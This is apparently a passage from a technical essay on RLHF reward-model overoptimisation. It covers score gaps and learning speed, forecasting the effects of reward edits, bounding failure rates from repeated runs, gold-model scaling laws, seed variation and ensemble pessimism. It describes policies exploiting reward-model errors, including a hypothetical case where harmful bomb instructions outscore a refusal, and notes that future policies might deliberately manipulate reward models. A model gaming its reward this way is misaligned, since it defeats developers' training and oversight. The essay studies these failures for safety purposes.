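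Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that these gaps affect how fast a policy learns. Let V be the variance of R̂ over the initial policy's answers, averaged over prompts. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). A perfectly accurate reward model that gives nearly equal scores to all likely answers can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since different policies give different answers.

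The explicit models in the UltraFeedback experiment had larger gaps than the implicit ones (1.01 versus 0.81 standard deviations on the original test set). Larger gaps should speed up training, but this helps only if R̂ ranks the answers correctly. The bound on learning time holds for any measure of reward, including a measure of harm, so small gaps slow down harmful changes as well as useful ones.

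### From a change in the reward model to a change in the policy

Developers who change a reward model usually have to train a policy on it to find out what effect the change has. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tried to predict the effect in advance. They made eight versions of a reward model, which gave more or less reward for features such as headings, list markers and closing summaries. They then trained each of six starting policies on each version and on the unaltered model as a control, for 54 runs in total.

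The forecast uses a sample of the starting policy's answers, each scored with the old and new reward models. It predicts that a feature will become more common in proportion to its covariance, among answers to the same prompt, with the change in score. For example, if the edit to the reward model raises scores most for answers with many headings, the policy is predicted to use more headings.

The forecast worked well for common features. The researchers set aside two of the eight versions because many answers reached the maximum length. For the other six, the forecast correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which it agreed across the starting policies, and it explained 82% of the standardised change after 200 training steps.

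Predicting harm was harder. The researchers also forecast how each edit would affect the gap between the reward model's scores and those of two stronger reward models, a rough measure of how much the policy was exploiting errors. Over the first 30 steps, the forecast ranked the edits almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200 the order had reversed, though it stayed the same for three real upgrades of the reward model.

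Rare answers are even harder for this method to predict. Suppose an edit raises the score of the cat-emoji answer from 0 to 2.38, which at λ = 0.1 makes that answer half of the optimal policy's output. With the coefficient 1/λ, which the theory gives for a fully trained policy, the covariance formula predicts an increase of only 0.002 percentage points, because it is a first-order approximation and the true effect grows exponentially with the score. In practice the forecast would probably be exactly zero. Wang and colleagues sampled 3,200 answers from each starting policy, and that many samples from πref would have only a 0.3% chance of including the cat-emoji answer.

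## Repeated training: measuring how often a learned reward misleads

Such forecasts are meant to spare developers from training a policy on every new reward model. The opposite approach is to repeat that training many times and count how often the policy turns out badly. This requires no theory of which solutions the learner tends to find, because the count directly estimates the likelihood of a bad policy, which Fluri and colleagues left out.

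### What the experimenter has to fix

Each run of the experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a task, meaning a set of prompts, a reference policy and a true reward R that the experimenter can compute.
2. Draw comparisons, label them according to R, and fit R̂ with a fresh random seed. The seed sets the initial weights of any new layers and the order of the training data.
3. Train a policy on R̂, stopping at a point fixed in advance.
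4. Compute the policy's regret under R, and record a failure if it is at least L.

The share of runs that fail estimates

q = probability that Reg(π̂) ≥ L,

where the randomness comes from the choice of task, the comparisons and the seeds.

A policy can fail because R̂ misled it or because small gaps between R̂'s scores slowed its learning. In one experiment, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that a perfectly accurate reward model with such gaps trained a worse policy than less accurate ones did. An experimenter should therefore record scores from R̂ as well as R, because both kinds of failed policy score badly on R but only the misled kind scores well on R̂.

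### What 30 clean runs establish

Suppose 30 independent runs produce no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)³⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches 9.5%. So the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 10%.

Surgeons have the same problem when they report keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule for them: after n cases without a complication, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. By this rule, a limit of one in a thousand requires 3,000 runs without a failure, and a limit of one in a million requires 3 million. A single failure in 30 runs raises the limit from 10% to about 15%.

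Thirty runs can still reveal a high failure rate. In the earlier bomb example with independent normal errors and no KL penalty, the optimal policy was harmful in 35% of cases when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3. A learner that bad would get through 30 runs without a failure only about twice in a million attempts. But 30 runs could not distinguish a learner with a failure rate of 0.7%, like the linear one with a shared harmfulness feature, from one with a rate of 0.03%. The first would get through without a failure 81% of the time and the second 99%.

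The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the 30 runs consist of ten seeds on each of three tasks, and the task alone determines whether training fails. The experimenter then has only three independent observations, and the upper limit is 63%. Sampling 1,000 answers from each policy doesn't add independent observations, because all of a policy's answers depend on the same R̂.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating an upper limit as a best guess can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose one training method has no failures in 30 runs and another has 50 in 1,000. The upper limits are about 10% and 6%, so a developer who compared them would choose the second method, even though it failed in 5% of its runs. The paper recommends combining the data with a prior that reflects everything already known about the failure rate. Standard priors meant to assume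 nothing can give different estimates. After 30 runs without a failure, a uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 3.1%, while the Jeffreys prior gives 1.6%. A more informative prior would have to come from experience with similar learners or from a theory of the learner, which the experimenter was hoping to do without.

### A reward model in the role of the truth

Step 1 requires a true reward that the experimenter can compute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

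They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-N selection, in which the KL divergence from the starting policy is ln N − (N − 1)/N. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

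- **Best-of-N:** gold score = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The experimenters fitted α and β separately for each method. Roughly, α measures how much optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Further optimisation makes the policy worse than it was before training.

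Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results for N up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The curves are smooth only as averages over many prompts, and one of their examples shows the gold score falling and then recovering on a single prompt. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, a small proxy chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With N between 100 and 1,000, it chose an answer about a tornado, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With N = 30,000, it chose a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55.

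Larger proxies and more data both improved the gold score, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, in that it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

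In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) extended this work to methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model, and found a similar rise and fall.

These studies measure average gold reward, not how often runs fail. Their curves show that a failure rate means little without a rule for when training stops. If a run counts as a failure when it ends with a lower gold score than the starting policy, both formulas imply that every run fails if training continues long enough.

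A gold model also makes the problem easier because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose answers that only look good. They add that the gold model and the proxies may make correlated errors. If both overrate long answers, for example, the experiment counts long answers as a success.

### How far more data helps

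Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, proposes one based on a simple model. Answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of them is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons say nothing about any other answer, so the most a policy can hope for is the best of those 2pM. If the policy's KL divergence is at most K, its average gain in true reward is at most

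σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The K part of this limit is the one given earlier for normal distributions. The M part grows very slowly; with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. The formula also suggests not optimising to a KL divergence much larger than ln(pM), because that adds risk without adding to the possible gain.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. The data clearly show that returns diminish quickly, but the exact formula is less certain.

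This experiment has two limitations as a way to estimate failure rates. The researchers picked the best N for each proxy by looking at the gold reward, which a developer can't do. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool for each prompt instead of training a policy, and such a pool would almost certainly contain no answers in a style as rare as the cat-emoji one.

### Reward models that agree until training begins

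Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came closer to the repeated experiment described above. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

On new data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. Models of the largest size, 3 billion parameters, averaged 69.2% accuracy on a dialogue task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time, on both the dialogue task and a summarisation task. During reinforcement learning on summaries, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers increasingly diverged, especially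 when the KL penalty was weak.

Fluri and colleagues worry about this situation, and here ordinary training produced it without anyone constructing a bad R̂ by hand. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for a more reassuring idea, that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. The two findings are compatible, since most of the points in Gao and colleagues' comparison were averages over several seeds. Equal loss may predict how well reward models do on average but be little help in predicting how well a developer's particular model will do.

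More recent work has found similar variation between seeds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained a reward model with five seeds and found that its overall score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011, but its score on a part of the benchmark that depends on subtle preferences varied by 0.072. Policy training also adds variation. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models on two reward objectives with three seeds each. For one objective, the measured effects across the three seeds were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant, so a researcher with a single run could have confidently reported an effect in either direction.

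The error bars that researchers usually report reflect only the limited number of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between runs was about twice as large. It compares repeating a run with a new seed to measuring the same object twice to find out how precise a ruler is.

In the T5 results, reward models from the same pretraining run overrated many of the same answers, so runs that share a pretrained model may not count as independent. A developer who will use one particular pretrained model can reasonably hold it fixed and vary only the seeds used after pretraining, but the resulting failure rate applies only to that model.

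### Using several reward models at once

If reward models trained with different seeds make different errors, combining them should make the errors harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters as the truth. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

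- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score from any member.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the average minus a multiple of the variance between members.

The last two are forms of pessimism that use disagreement between members to measure uncertainty. With best-of-N selection, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% compared with a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Neither pessimistic rule led to over-optimisation for N up to 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the pessimistic rules prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

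Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked best. On the summarisation task, best-of-N answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on these data showed more exploitation after reinforcement learning, which suggests the first judge shared some of the reward models' errors.

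Some exploitation succeeded against every member of the ensemble. On the dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data had a particular list format, but after training on the ensemble, about 50% of answers did. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way, so they agree and the ensemble's measured uncertainty is low.

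The bomb example shows how much an ensemble's reliability depends on shared errors among its models. With the same normal errors as before and no KL penalty, a single reward model has a 35% chance of scoring some harmful style above the refusal. The table gives the chance that an ensemble's average score does the same.

| Ensemble | Errors independent between members | Half the error variance shared by all members |
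|---|---|---|
| 5 members | about 1 in 20 billion | 0.8% |
| Unlimited members | 0 | 0.12% |

If the members share all their errors, the chance stays at 35% no matter how many members there are. A rule such as "penalise harm only in English" could easily be a shared error, because every member learns from the same English comparisons.

Ensembles that use fewer computing resources may be more exposed to this problem. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including some whose members share one network except for the final layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version with three final layers. Over three seeds, gold reward rose and then fell as usual under ordinary PPO. The shared network reduced this overoptimisation and used fewer resources than three separate models. But its members have even more in common than fine-tuned copies of one pretrained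 model.

### One formula for combining the scores

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of a single formula. They treat the score of an answer as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who shifts it towards low scores, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence. If this cost has the same weight λ as the policy's own KL penalty, the score after the adversary's best move is

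−λ log(average of exp(−R̂/λ))

where the average is over the distribution, or in practice over the ensemble. As λ grows, the formula approaches the mean, and as λ shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the distribution is normal, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. This is the uncertainty-weighted rule, with a weight that developers would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

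Suppose eight of ten reward models score the cat-emoji answer at 2 and the other two score it at 0. The mean is 1.6, above the refusal's score of 1. At λ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.16, so the two low scores almost entirely determine the result. At λ = 1, it gives 1.18, but at that λ the KL penalty itself keeps the answer rare. The version for normal distributions gives about −2 at λ = 0.1, lower than any model's score, because eight 2s and two 0s are far from normally distributed.

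The June 2026 paper reports no experiments, and its formula depends on an accurate estimate of uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%, even if their scores are normally distributed. A more serious problem is that the formula uses disagreement between the models, so it cannot detect an error they all share. If they all score the cat-emoji answer at 3, for example, the variance is zero and the formula also gives 3.

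### Measurement compared with proof

A measured failure rate applies only to the population from which the experimenter drew the runs, whereas a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. But it reflects everything that happens in real training, including imperfect optimisers, inherited representations and lucky or unlucky seeds. The theorems in earlier sections mostly leave these out or simplify them.

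For moderate failures, I think measurement is a better guide than theory. If a training method misleads the policy in a third of runs, a few dozen runs will almost certainly reveal it, and no current theory of deep learning could predict that figure reliably. Measurement is impractical for rare, severe failures, because nobody can train a large language model 3 million times to show that fewer than one run in a million ends in disaster.

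Developers can repeat the experiment more often with small models, but then they have to assume that the results carry over to large ones. Gao and colleagues found smooth trends that give some support for this assumption, but they warn that their formulas may fail once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model. They did not expect the models they tested to do this.

The 10% limit does not apply if a developer adjusts the training method until 30 runs pass, because those runs were used to select the method. The limit would apply again if 30 new runs with the final method all passed.

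Some failures are much easier to look for. In the bomb example, R doesn't require a gold model, because working instructions are harmful whatever their style. An experimenter could write out all 1,000 styles, train 30 reward models, and have each one score every style. Given those scores, λ and πref, the exponential formula gives the optimal policy without any policy training. The 30,000 scores would also show how widely the errors vary and how much they are shared across styles and seeds, which a count of failures doesn't show. But they wouldn't cover styles that nobody thought to write. To estimate a failure rate far below 10%, the experimenter would also have to extrapolate from the observed errors to more extreme ones, which again requires an assumption about the tails of the error distribution.
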